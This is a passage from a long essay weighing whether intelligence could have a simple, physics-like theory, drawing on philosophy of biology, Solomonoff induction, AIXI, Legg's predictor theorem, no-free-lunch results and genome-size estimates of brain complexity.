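Daniel Filan, also an AI safety researcher, objected that people have built successful companies on theories of management, and constitutions on theories of liberty, although neither kind of theory is at all precise. Shah replied that companies and constitutions are only one layer above the theory. Filan also noted that a layer can allow for errors in the layers below it, as a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. That works if engineers know roughly how often the parts fail. An engineer using a theory of intelligence would need a similar estimate of where the theory goes wrong, and Shah doubted that anyone would find a tight estimate.

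Shah's test is stricter than the argument from physics requires, since a theory can be simple without being precise enough to build on. But a theory of intelligence would have to pass the test for people to apply it as engineers apply mechanics. The Price equation is exact but doesn't pass by itself, because a user has to measure the fitnesses first.

### Laws and accidents

*The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (Beatty 1995) argues that distinctively biological generalisations are never laws and, at most, merely happen to be true. Beatty uses a standard example to illustrate the difference. There is probably no solid gold sphere a hundred metres across, but nothing in nature forbids one. A sphere of enriched uranium that size is impossible, because it would far exceed the critical mass and start a runaway chain reaction. Organisms obey physics and chemistry, but Beatty argues that whatever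 else is true of them is an outcome of evolution that could have been different.

The Krebs cycle is a series of eight reactions by which most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food. Each reaction is ordinary chemistry and would occur anywhere under the same conditions. So many organisms use the whole series because of evolution, and some species bypass two steps. Mendel's first law is similar. Under this law, each member of a pair of genes goes into half of an organism's eggs or sperm, but certain genes get into more than half. The even split itself depends on genes that could change.

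Evolution can also produce different results from the same starting point under the same pressures, because useful mutations arise at random and most problems have several solutions. Darwin found that orchids descended from one ancestor had evolved many different devices for getting insects to carry their pollen, often formed from different parts of the flower. Animals in cold climates tend to be larger than their relatives in warm ones, since a large body loses heat more slowly, but the rule has many exceptions because thick fur and burrowing also keep animals warm.

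If Beatty is right, many regularities in human thought may, like the Krebs cycle, reflect one evolutionary solution among many. The number of items people can hold in mind at once may be an example. Other regularities don't depend on evolution. The typical error in an average of n independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which limits any learner that relies on such averages, whatever it is made of.

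Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, thinks Beatty's examples point to laws at a deeper level. If certain conditions caused the even split of genes to evolve, then it should be generally true that such conditions lead to such a split, whether or not they ever occurred. Sober believes that truths of this sort in evolutionary biology are mathematical, and he is willing to call them laws. An example is Ronald Fisher's theorem that fitness increases at a rate equal to the heritable variation in fitness. (Frank points out in a 2026 paper that the theorem covers only the direct effect of changes in gene frequencies, so average fitness need not rise at that rate.) Beatty reserves the word "law" for empirical statements. The two philosophers therefore agree that evolution has no empirical laws, and differ mainly over whether the mathematical truths count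 as laws.

Beatty also argues from the behaviour of biologists, who often accept several mechanisms for the same kind of event and argue about how common each one is. Sober replies that physicists do this too. Gravity largely explains how a bowling ball falls, while how a feather falls depends heavily on air resistance, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of falling bodies.

Spherical viruses are an intermediate case. According to *Laws of biological design*, their shells consist of 60T protein units, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. The formula allows shells of 60, 180 or 240 units but not 120. Evolution need not have produced spherical viruses, but any that exist must fit this geometry. Similarly, a law of intelligence could apply to every system that learns in a certain way, even if brains came to learn that way by accident. In *Pragmatic laws*, Mitchell allows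 for such cases by treating contingency as something that varies in kind and degree.

### Coastlines and grammars

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning agents, rejects Ngo's comparison. She thinks a theory should be about as simple as the description of its subject. A theory of planets in general can be short, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because it takes a lot of information to pick out Africa from the countless possible continents. In her view, the messiness of human brains is like the shape of a coastline, and a theory of intelligence needn't include it because the theory should cover all possible minds.

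Description length gives this idea some support. "All strings of a million digits" is a very short description, although almost every string it covers is incompressible. But a theory of the whole collection contains almost no information about any particular member. Kosoy accepts something like this, and expects a theory of intelligence to resemble computational complexity theory, in which mathematicians classify problems by how much computation they require. Such a theory can show that no fast general method exists, but it need not supply the best practical one.

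Kosoy also argues that rationality is more fundamental than physics, because people need it to find the correct physics. Ngo answers that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, but mathematics is much more complicated than the game. His answer seems right, since astronomers needed observatories to discover how planets move, and an observatory is far more complicated than Kepler's laws.

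Another participant in the discussion worried that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two square grids of numbers takes about n³ steps for grids n numbers wide, or a billion steps if n is 1,000. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8 steps, or about 250 million, and even faster methods are more complicated still. Kosoy replied that even if there were an endless sequence of better and longer algorithms, mathematicians could understand the problem by proving that the sequence had no end. In that case there would be a simple theory of intelligence but no simple program that was as intelligent as possible.

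Language, like a coastline, is hard to describe simply. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, whose title plays on Wigner's, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) warn that nobody has solved problems such as understanding language with neat formulas like F = ma. They remark that economists suffer from physics envy, and that one informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. They advise researchers to accept the complexity and let algorithms build models from huge amounts of ordinary, untidy text. In a blog post about the paper, Pereira describes this as no longer pretending that the goal is to write "extremely elegant theories".

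At 3,000 characters a page, the grammar has about five million characters, compared with 11,000 for the outline of AlphaZero. But most of it is information about English, not about the ability to learn English. Nettle mentions a child of Japanese descent who grows up in California and speaks Californian English, while her cousin in Japan speaks Japanese, so the same kind of brain can learn either language. The paper is therefore good evidence that a fluent speaker's mind has no short description, since it must contain something that does what the grammar does. It is weak evidence against a short learning program, and the paper's own advice calls for something close to such a program.

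### From handaxes to reactors

The range of things people can do is the best reason to think intelligence resembles something in physics. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans went from handaxes to nuclear reactors, and infer that evolution found an underlying pattern it could use again and again. They also consider whether the mind has "a hundred different tools" for different problems, and ask how the brain would then invent such tools.

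Ngo agrees that the breadth of human ability supports a simple theory of intelligence, but he points out that fitness is similarly broad. Rabbits flourished in Australia, where none of their ancestors had lived, but this didn't make their fitness any easier to describe with a formula.

A toolbox of general-purpose parts could also explain the step from handaxes to reactors. Suppose the brain had 20 unrelated parts for things like remembering places, copying movements, using language, judging causes and imagining how objects fit together, with none specifically for building reactors. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20, and more than a million ways to choose any number of them. By combining these parts, the brain could handle many tasks its ancestors never faced and invent new tools. But something would have to select and combine the parts. Yudkowsky and Soares would be largely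 right if most of the brain's ability to solve new problems came from that something, but not if it were just one more part among many.

The pattern of human strengths and weaknesses fits the toolbox view at least as well. People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without effort, but most can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, which a basic calculator can do. If one general method did everything, it would be odd for people to be so bad at a problem with such a simple solution. But most children can learn to read and do algebra, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for either. A mixed design, with one learning procedure and many specialised parts, would account for both facts.

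It is also unclear how much of the achievement is due to the brain. People with brains like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and nobody could have built a reactor without the mathematics, metallurgy and chemistry that earlier generations had worked out. Similarly, when culture helps people survive and reproduce, Nettle finds it hard to tell how much is due to cultural transmission and how much to the evolved mind. Defenders of a single pattern can reply that chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another but have not accumulated anything comparable. Something about human brains must make such accumulation possible, though it could be a fairly narrow change, such as better imitation or language, in a brain that already had many parts.

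Even a real common factor need not be a common mechanism. Sober says that a fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium probably don't have much in common physically. Biologists can still theorise about fitness because it plays the same role in all three. A handaxe maker and a reactor designer are much more alike than a zebra and a dandelion, so the case for a shared mechanism is stronger for humans than for all possible minds, which might have nothing in common except that they reach their goals.

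As further evidence of regularity in the brain, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some people with amnesia tell the same joke again and again, word for word. A stable calculation must produce the joke, so they conclude that scientists could in principle trace the steps. That is reasonable, but a stable calculation can still be long.

### Is there such a thing as perfect rationality?

In a later exchange with Demski, Ngo decided that he had treated two separate questions as one. The first is how lawlike the best description of the workings of intelligence will be. The second is whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, so that it makes sense to speak of perfect rationality. He came to think that his original disagreement was mainly about the second question.

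Ngo doubts that perfect fitness means anything, because an organism could always live longer or leave more offspring, and what helps it in one environment harms it in another. Perfect rationality might be equally meaningless, even if one person is clearly more intelligent than another. Ngo compares research on ideal agents with Einstein's thought experiments about extreme speeds. He doubts that anyone would have discovered evolution by thinking about organisms with unlimited children, rather than by studying real organisms as Darwin did.

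The two questions have independent answers. Momentum obeys an exact law, but there is no such thing as perfect momentum. Perfect play in chess has an exact definition, but the way people choose their moves follows no simple law. So a mathematical ideal of intelligence could exist even if brains were a jumble of parts, and brains could follow simple laws even if the ideal made no sense. From the start, Ngo had excluded brute-force ideals such as AIXI, which defines a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. He thinks AIXI is no more a simple description of intelligence than physics is of biology.

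Demski partly agreed with Ngo's doubts about the ideal of perfect rationality, but thought it was a useful starting point. He said his field had inherited the ideal from decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic by adding the limits that real reasoners face. Ngo replied that this wouldn't get far if the ideal was incoherent. Demski answered that probability theory grew out of gambling games and statisticians now use it every day, although no gambler or statistician reasons perfectly.

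## Mathematical definitions of ideal intelligence and their limits

The ideal of perfect rationality that Demski took as his starting point has an exact definition that fits on one line. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out the part that makes predictions, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added the part that chooses actions. Ngo did not count this definition as a simple description of intelligence, but it does show that a short definition can specify a lot.

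### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's problem is to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Other problems can be put in this form. For instance, Rathmanner and Hutter point out that classifying objects amounts to continuing a list in which each object is followed by its class.

The method is to consider every possible program, discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far, and let the rest vote on the next digit. A program of length l gets a vote of 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves its influence. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out, the weight of a string x is

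M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose a very poor language has only four programs:

| Program | Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0000000… | 8/32 |
| B | 3 bits | 0101010… | 4/32 |
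| C | 3 bits | 1111111… | 4/32 |
| D | 5 bits | 0001111… | 1/32 |

Before any data arrive, A, B and D predict a 0 and hold 13/17 of the weight, so the chance of a 0 is 76 per cent. If a 0 appears, C drops out, and the chance of another 0 is 9/13, or 69 per cent. After 00, only A and D remain, and both predict a 0. After 000 they disagree, and the chance of a fourth 0 is 8/9, or 89 per cent. If the fourth digit is a 1, only D is left and the predictor makes no more mistakes. A real programming language has infinitely many programs, so the predictor never becomes completely certain.

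The predictor learns quickly. It makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the whole sequence. Whenever the predictor favours the wrong digit, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated, because the programs that agreed with the right digit had no more than half. The total weight starts at one or less and can never fall below 2^(−K), the weight of that shortest program. Program D has five bits, so its sequence could have caused at most five mistakes, and it caused one. If the data are partly random, some mistakes are unavoidable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that if someone who knew the true probabilities would make E mistakes, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most E plus a constant times √E.

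### AIXI in one line

An intelligent agent has to act as well as predict. Hutter's agent, called AIXI, takes an action aₖ at step k and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, a number that is high when things go well. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula for choosing the action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−l(q)).

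The symbols are easiest to explain from right to left:

- q is a program that might be running the agent's environment, and l(q) is its length in bits. The sum covers every q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. In other words, a general-purpose computer U that receives q and the agent's actions must output exactly these observations and rewards, including the ones the agent has already had.

- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the last step, m.

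- Each Σ(or) averages over what the environment might do next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns.

- arg max selects the action for which the whole calculation gives the highest value.

Suppose that AIXI has one action left and that only two programs fit its experience. Under a 3-bit program, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. Under a 5-bit program, going left earns nothing and going right earns 10. Going left is worth 1 × 1/8 = 0.125, and going right is worth 10 × 1/32 = 0.3125. AIXI goes right, even though the program under which going right earns nothing is four times as probable as the other.

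Hutter measures intelligence by how well an agent performs in a large range of environments, which is roughly its ability to learn about them and reach goals in them. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure. Planning is built into AIXI's formula, and Hutter expects other abilities, such as logical reasoning and creativity, to emerge because they help to earn reward. He acknowledges that most of these claims lack proofs.

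Hutter also uses a form of the argument from physics. Short formulas produce fractals, and the complexity of chemistry emerges from simple physical laws, so he sees no reason in advance why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a simple description too. This is the weak version of the argument, but unlike Nielsen and Domingos, Hutter can write the description down. It describes only ideal intelligence, and he thinks a model of human intelligence will probably be messy.

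A definition of ideal intelligence would be useful even if computing power were unlimited. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself show anyone how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had defined those problems exactly. AIXI is a proposal for what solving them would mean. But it begins with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn from experience to see, move and speak. Hutter remarks that a robot controlled by AIXI would run out of battery unless it had a teacher at first.

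### Why no computer can run AIXI

To calculate M(x), a computer would have to find every program whose output begins with x. It can run a program and wait, but a program that has printed nothing for a year may print x tomorrow or run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, and for the same reason none can tell which will eventually print x.

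A computer can at least approximate M(x) from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. This total never falls, but a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall. In the example with four programs, suppose the data are 000 and D needs an hour to print its first digits. For that hour the estimated chance of another 0 is 100 per cent, and then it drops to 89 per cent. With infinitely many programs, those that print their digits later might raise or lower the estimate again. The estimates eventually converge to the right value, a property called limit computability, but we can't know how close they are at any given time.

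AIXI is harder to compute. Hutter described it as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI as originally defined, with an endless future, is not. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing, and no calculation can establish that they are tied. The other is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which is harder still to check. Leike and Hutter fix both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, which makes the agent limit-computable. They think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

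Hutter's AIXItl is a version of AIXI that limits program length and running time so that a computer could run it in principle. It performs at least as well as any agent that can prove its own performance and whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per action. If l were 88,000, the length of the AlphaZero outline, 2^l would have more than 26,000 digits.

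Researchers have built much cruder approximations. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a narrow family of models from data compression instead of all programs, and samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This is a success for a method derived from a one-line formula, but most of the reduction in computing time came from choosing what to leave out, which the formula doesn't specify.

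### A short program that is almost as fast as any other

A defender of simplicity might reply that the search for fast methods could itself be simple. It can be, in a sense. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a short program that takes an exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and an input x. It then divides the computer's time among three routines:

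- A tenth of the time goes to listing all possible proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit, the routine adds that program to a list.

- Another tenth goes to calculating what each of these time limits comes to for the input x.

- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever listed program has the lowest limit so far. The routine gives it one step, then starts again with two, four, eight and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

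For every program p that has such a proof, with time limit t(x), the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the running routine. Because of the repeated doubling, all its attempts together may take up to four times the limit, and it gets only 80 per cent of the computer, and 4/0.8 = 5.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Nobody knew whether any method could do this in only about n² log n steps. If such a method exists, and can be proved correct and that fast, then Hutter's program already multiplies large enough matrices in at most about five times as long, even if no mathematician has discovered the method.

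The trouble is the constant c. If the proof is L bits long, then

c = 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²),

because the program has to get through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the right one. The O(L²) is the time needed to check a proof, which grows with the square of its length. Take a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, and suppose that checking it takes exactly L² steps. Then c is about 10^309. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Useful proofs are usually much longer than 125 characters, and each additional bit doubles the wait. Hutter himself calls the constants tremendous. His program is also no help with problems that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising a friend's face.

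Hutter's search program has a fixed length apart from the specification of the problem. He concludes from his theorem that, among the programs that provably solve a problem, one of the shortest is always within a constant factor of the fastest on large inputs. A longer program can save a fixed number of steps but not much more. By this measure of speed, which is common in computer science, simplicity and speed do not conflict. But the measure leaves out the search program's fixed number of steps, which is too large for any computer in the universe to carry out.

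Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Such a problem has an endless sequence of programs, each much faster than the one before, and Hutter notes that the programs increase in length. Kosoy had allowed for such a sequence in her defence of a theory of intelligence. Hutter's search avoids the theorem by ignoring programs that have no proof. Salamon and colleagues take Blum's result to suggest that nobody may be able to predict some physical processes faster than by letting them happen. If so, no finite intelligence, simple or complicated, could foresee everything.

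Salamon and colleagues say that general-purpose learning programs fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They treat this as modest evidence for a simple account of intelligence, but add that it leaves open whether any equally general program could run on realistic hardware. It seems to be hardly any evidence, because with unlimited computation, "try everything and keep what works" is a short, complete recipe for chess, prediction, action and inventing algorithms. The recipe would be just as short if the human brain contained ten thousand unrelated mechanisms. The remaining dispute is whether a simple method can also work in the time a brain or computer has.

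### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is elegant and general but not computable. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006), who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no computable predictor is both elegant and nearly as general. He defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always outputs a guess at the next digit. The predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The definition sets no limit on how long each guess takes or how much data the predictor needs.

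The proof depends on a trick for defeating any predictor, which is to make each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess whichever digit has been more common so far, and guess 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 101010…, which is about as simple as a pattern can be, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

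The general argument has four steps:

1. Let p be any predictor. Build a sequence ω by running p on the digits so far and always writing down the opposite of its guess. Then p never learns ω.
2. A program for ω needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, then K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, where K is the description length.
3. Now suppose that p learns every sequence whose description length is at most n. Since p does not learn ω, the description length of ω must be greater than n.
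4. Therefore n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, and so K(p) > n − c.

If the instructions for reversing the predictor's guesses take 100 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to 10,000 bits must be more than 9,900 bits long. Guessing at random does not help much, because the sequence can always continue with whichever digit the predictor considers less likely. Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from this limit only because no program can compute its guesses.

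Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits is enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. After seeing k digits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then predicts the next digit printed by one that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the endless programs have printed that many digits, and any that agree with the data will continue to do so. Writing down h takes about n bits, and for n = 1,000 the whole predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus some fixed instructions. The instructions are simple, and almost all of the length comes from h, which no general method can calculate. If one could, the predictor would need to store only n, which takes about ten bits, and this would contradict the theorem.

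Legg then adapts Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent and sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system and any number n, one can write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system until it finds one that some predictor p learns every sequence of up to n bits, and then prints p. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log n bits. If it ever succeeded, the program itself would be a description of p of roughly that length. But p must have a description length of about n, which for large n is far greater, so the program never succeeds. Such predictors exist, but beyond a certain n the system contains no proof that any particular program is one. Legg estimates that this happens at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming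 language.

He concludes that no computable theory of prediction is both elegant and highly general, and that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends both results to agents, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards.

### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's theorem is correct, but it is weaker evidence against a simple learning program than his conclusion suggests. The minimum length of a predictor grows only about as fast as n, the complexity of the sequences it must learn to predict. The theorem doesn't rule out a one-megabyte predictor, smaller than many photo files, that can learn nearly every pattern a megabyte of code can generate.

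The theorem also applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. A predictor that fails on some or even most of these sequences could still learn everything that people care about. And a simple predictor can learn some sequences that are far more complex than itself. Legg gives the example of a predictor that always guesses 0. It eventually gets everything right on any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if a billion random digits come first. A less trivial example is a string of a million coin tosses repeated over and over. Its description length is about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition will predict it perfectly after seeing enough repeats, because the program can get the million bits from the data.

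Legg also proves that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps for the nth digit, for all n beyond some point. For the 300th digit, this limit is about 10^90 steps, more than any known physical process could carry out. Only sequences that keep exceeding the limit require a long predictor, and Legg describes them as practically impossible to compute. If the world can be computed within this limit, predicting it does not require a complex predictor.

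This is not very reassuring, because the short predictor also works by trying everything. After 100 digits, it runs all programs of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 10^60 steps in total. If we require a fast predictor, the sequences that defeat it can also be computed quickly. For example, if a predictor takes one second per guess, a computer can produce the opposite sequence at one digit per second. Legg notes that his theorem still holds when the measure of complexity takes computing time into account. Every short, fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a short and fairly fast program can generate.

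So how much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether the world contains sequences that a given learner can't predict. An opponent in a guessing game who had a copy of your program could produce one by always doing the opposite of what it predicts. But the weather and the motions of the planets don't depend on anyone's forecasts, and for most of what people learn, there is no obvious reason for the data to be the one kind that a given learner can't handle.

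### The choice of language

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the trick of reversing every guess against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal logic of induction. Recent critics of Solomonoff have used it again, and they also object that the formulas depend on a choice of computer or programming language, written U.

Neth compares two short Python programs. A two-line program prints 0s for ever, and a six-line program prints ten 0s and then 1s. After ten 0s, a predictor based on Python will predict another 0. But someone could invent a language in which printing ten 0s and then 1s takes a single command, while printing endless 0s takes a long program. A predictor based on that language will predict a 1. Both languages are fully general, and Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer Python.

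Defenders reasonably reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a translator between the two languages takes 10,000 bits, the odd language can raise the limit of K mistakes by at most 10,000, which is negligible over a long enough sequence. But 10,000 extra mistakes would be serious for an animal that has to find food this week. Defenders also argue that, although nobody can compute the predictor, people can approximate it, for instance by stopping every program after a fixed time.

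Neth argues that these two replies do not fit together. Every computable approximation gives some sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may do this for different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Neth illustrates this with two very simple predictors. One treats every digit as a fair coin toss, and the other gives a probability of one to every digit being 0. After a million 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of one half. One could require all approximations to give zero probability to the same sequences, but that would mean ruling out certain patterns before seeing any data, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid.

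Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the method supports a preference for simplicity. The predictor learns every computable pattern because every program has some weight, and almost any other way of distributing the weights would have the same effect. In the table of four programs, one could exchange the weights of A and D, and the predictor would still end up right about both sequences. The weights do affect how many mistakes it makes first. It may make up to five on a sequence whose program has a weight of 1/32, but only two if the weight is 1/4. Favouring simple programs therefore lowers the limit on mistakes for the sequences they produce. But any distribution must give most programs very little weight, because infinitely many programs share a total weight of one, and Sterkenburg points out that every predictor can be described as favouring whatever is simple in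 some language.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if one picks a suitable language and limits. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore means little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers should instead accept that every real learning method has a bias and think hard about what that bias should be.

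AIXI is still short despite these objections, but they show that its shortness is partly an effect of notation. The formula is the same length whether U is a bare machine that needs millions of mistakes to discover three-dimensional space or one with space, objects and other people built in. A practical learner's success depends heavily on which machine U is.

### Why learning needs a structured world

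The no-free-lunch theorems make the need for bias precise. Suppose three objects each have a label, 0 or 1, and a learner sees two of the labels and guesses the third. There are eight ways to label three objects. Whatever the learner has seen, exactly two of the eight fit, and they give the third object different labels. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, including one that deliberately guesses against the pattern. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every learner scores 50 per cent on examples it has not seen.

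Some researchers have concluded from the no free lunch theorem that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, which would count against a single simple learning program. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) disagree in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, because the theorem averages over the wrong problems. It treats all labellings as equally likely, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than themselves, so there is nothing to learn. Real labels can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues showed this by using a trained network to compress the labels of a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. A plain list needs 3.3 bits per label, while the compressed network, the code to unpack it and the corrections for its errors together took far less. Random labels would almost never allow such a saving.

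They also tested whether one bias can suit unrelated problems. They took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels much more readily than random ones, and the researchers proved that much of this success would carry over to new examples. Language models showed a similar bias. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave far higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained networks of the same design tended to favor them.

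This is good evidence that many real problems share enough structure for one learner to handle them. It probably overstates how many, since researchers tend to collect and publish data on questions they expect a program to answer. A short description is also not enough to make something learnable, because the learner must be able to detect the structure in the time available. Rule 30, which updates a row of cells, takes only eight bits to specify, but Finzi and colleagues' networks could find no structure in the patterns it produced.

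Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind the theorems absurd for the real world. Nobody who has seen only black ravens all their life thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. But they concede that trusting induction because it has worked before is itself induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) takes the middle position that a learning method can be justified relative to certain assumptions about the world, but never absolutely.

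The simplicity of physics is relevant to this argument because local and uniform laws are one reason the world contains patterns that a learner can find. Salamon and colleagues argue that if a general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have some general intelligibility in common. They do not assume that the human mind relies mainly on what these tasks share. Our success might come largely from biases that evolution fitted to particular problems, such as faces, language and the behaviour of solid objects, and no theorem about ideal agents can determine how much of our success comes from these biases.

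## What the brain suggests

Any bias that evolution gave the brain for handling faces, language or solid objects must be inherited mainly through the genome. The genome has a small, measurable size, which limits how much a brain can have built in. Nielsen uses this limit to argue in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that the brain's design is much less complicated than its wiring.

### Nielsen's calculation

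DNA is a chain of base pairs of four possible kinds, so each pair takes two bits to record. Nielsen starts with the 125 million base pairs, out of about three billion, at which humans and chimpanzees differ. Recording them takes 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, but he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text contains about one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. The brain-related half is therefore equivalent to about 25 million words, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible.

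A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Describing each connection with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits (7 × 10^16), more than half a billion times the information in the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. Nielsen concludes that our genes cannot list the connections and must instead specify a broad architecture and some basic principles. He thinks people could understand these principles collectively, since the genetic difference would fill about 30 Bibles, which is too much for one reader but not for a group of specialists.

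However, Nielsen's 125 million bits describe only the differences between the genetic instructions for a human brain and a chimpanzee's, whereas his 70 quadrillion describe a complete human brain, including everything it shares with a chimpanzee's. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses the whole genome instead. Picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so specifying 100 trillion connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, even without recording their strengths. The genome can hold only about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This is about 600,000 times too small, so Nielsen's main conclusion still holds.

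Which genetic figure matters depends on what one wants to explain. Chimpanzees can learn about and reach goals in many situations, so they are quite intelligent in the ordinary sense. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the 125 million bits, but admits that humans may be only a minor upgrade on chimpanzees. In that case, most of the explanation lies in the DNA the two species share.

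### The complete ape genomes

Nielsen's figure of 125 million is based on the first draft of the chimpanzee genome. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn (2006), in *What makes us human*, break it into about 35 million single-letter differences and roughly 90 million bases that one species has and the other lacks. The draft left out many repetitive stretches of DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, filled in nearly all of them for six ape species. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with another's, compared with the 4 per cent in Nielsen's calculation. The highest figures come from gorillas, so the figure for chimpanzees should be nearer the bottom of the range.

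Keeping the rest of Nielsen's method, including the assumption that half the difference concerns the brain, gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Bits for the brain | How many times larger the wiring is |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's 125 million base pairs | 125 million | 560 million |
| 12.5 per cent of the genome | 390 million | 180 million |
| 27.3 per cent of the genome | 850 million | 80 million |
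| The whole genome, all assigned to the brain | 6 billion | 12 million |

The new genomes therefore raise the estimate three- to sevenfold, which makes little difference to a gap this wide.

Counting bases is a crude way to measure description length. In gorillas, 3.8 million bases consist of a repeated sequence of about 36 bases. At two bits each, they count as 7.6 million bits, but a very short program could print them if all the copies were identical. Yoo and colleagues also attribute part of the mismatch to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. On the other hand, Nielsen counts two bits for each changed letter and none for its position. Specifying 35 million positions out of three billion takes up to about eight bits per position, or about 275 million bits in total, which is more than his total for all the differences.

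Most of the changes probably have no effect on the brain. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, expect only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations to contribute much to human traits. They identified 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. These regions cover 1.7 million bases, or 3.4 million bits, and some switch genes on or off in the developing brain. But the researchers selected them for speed of change, which partly reflects high mutation rates, so 3.4 million bits is not an estimate of what makes human brains special.

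### What the genome leaves out

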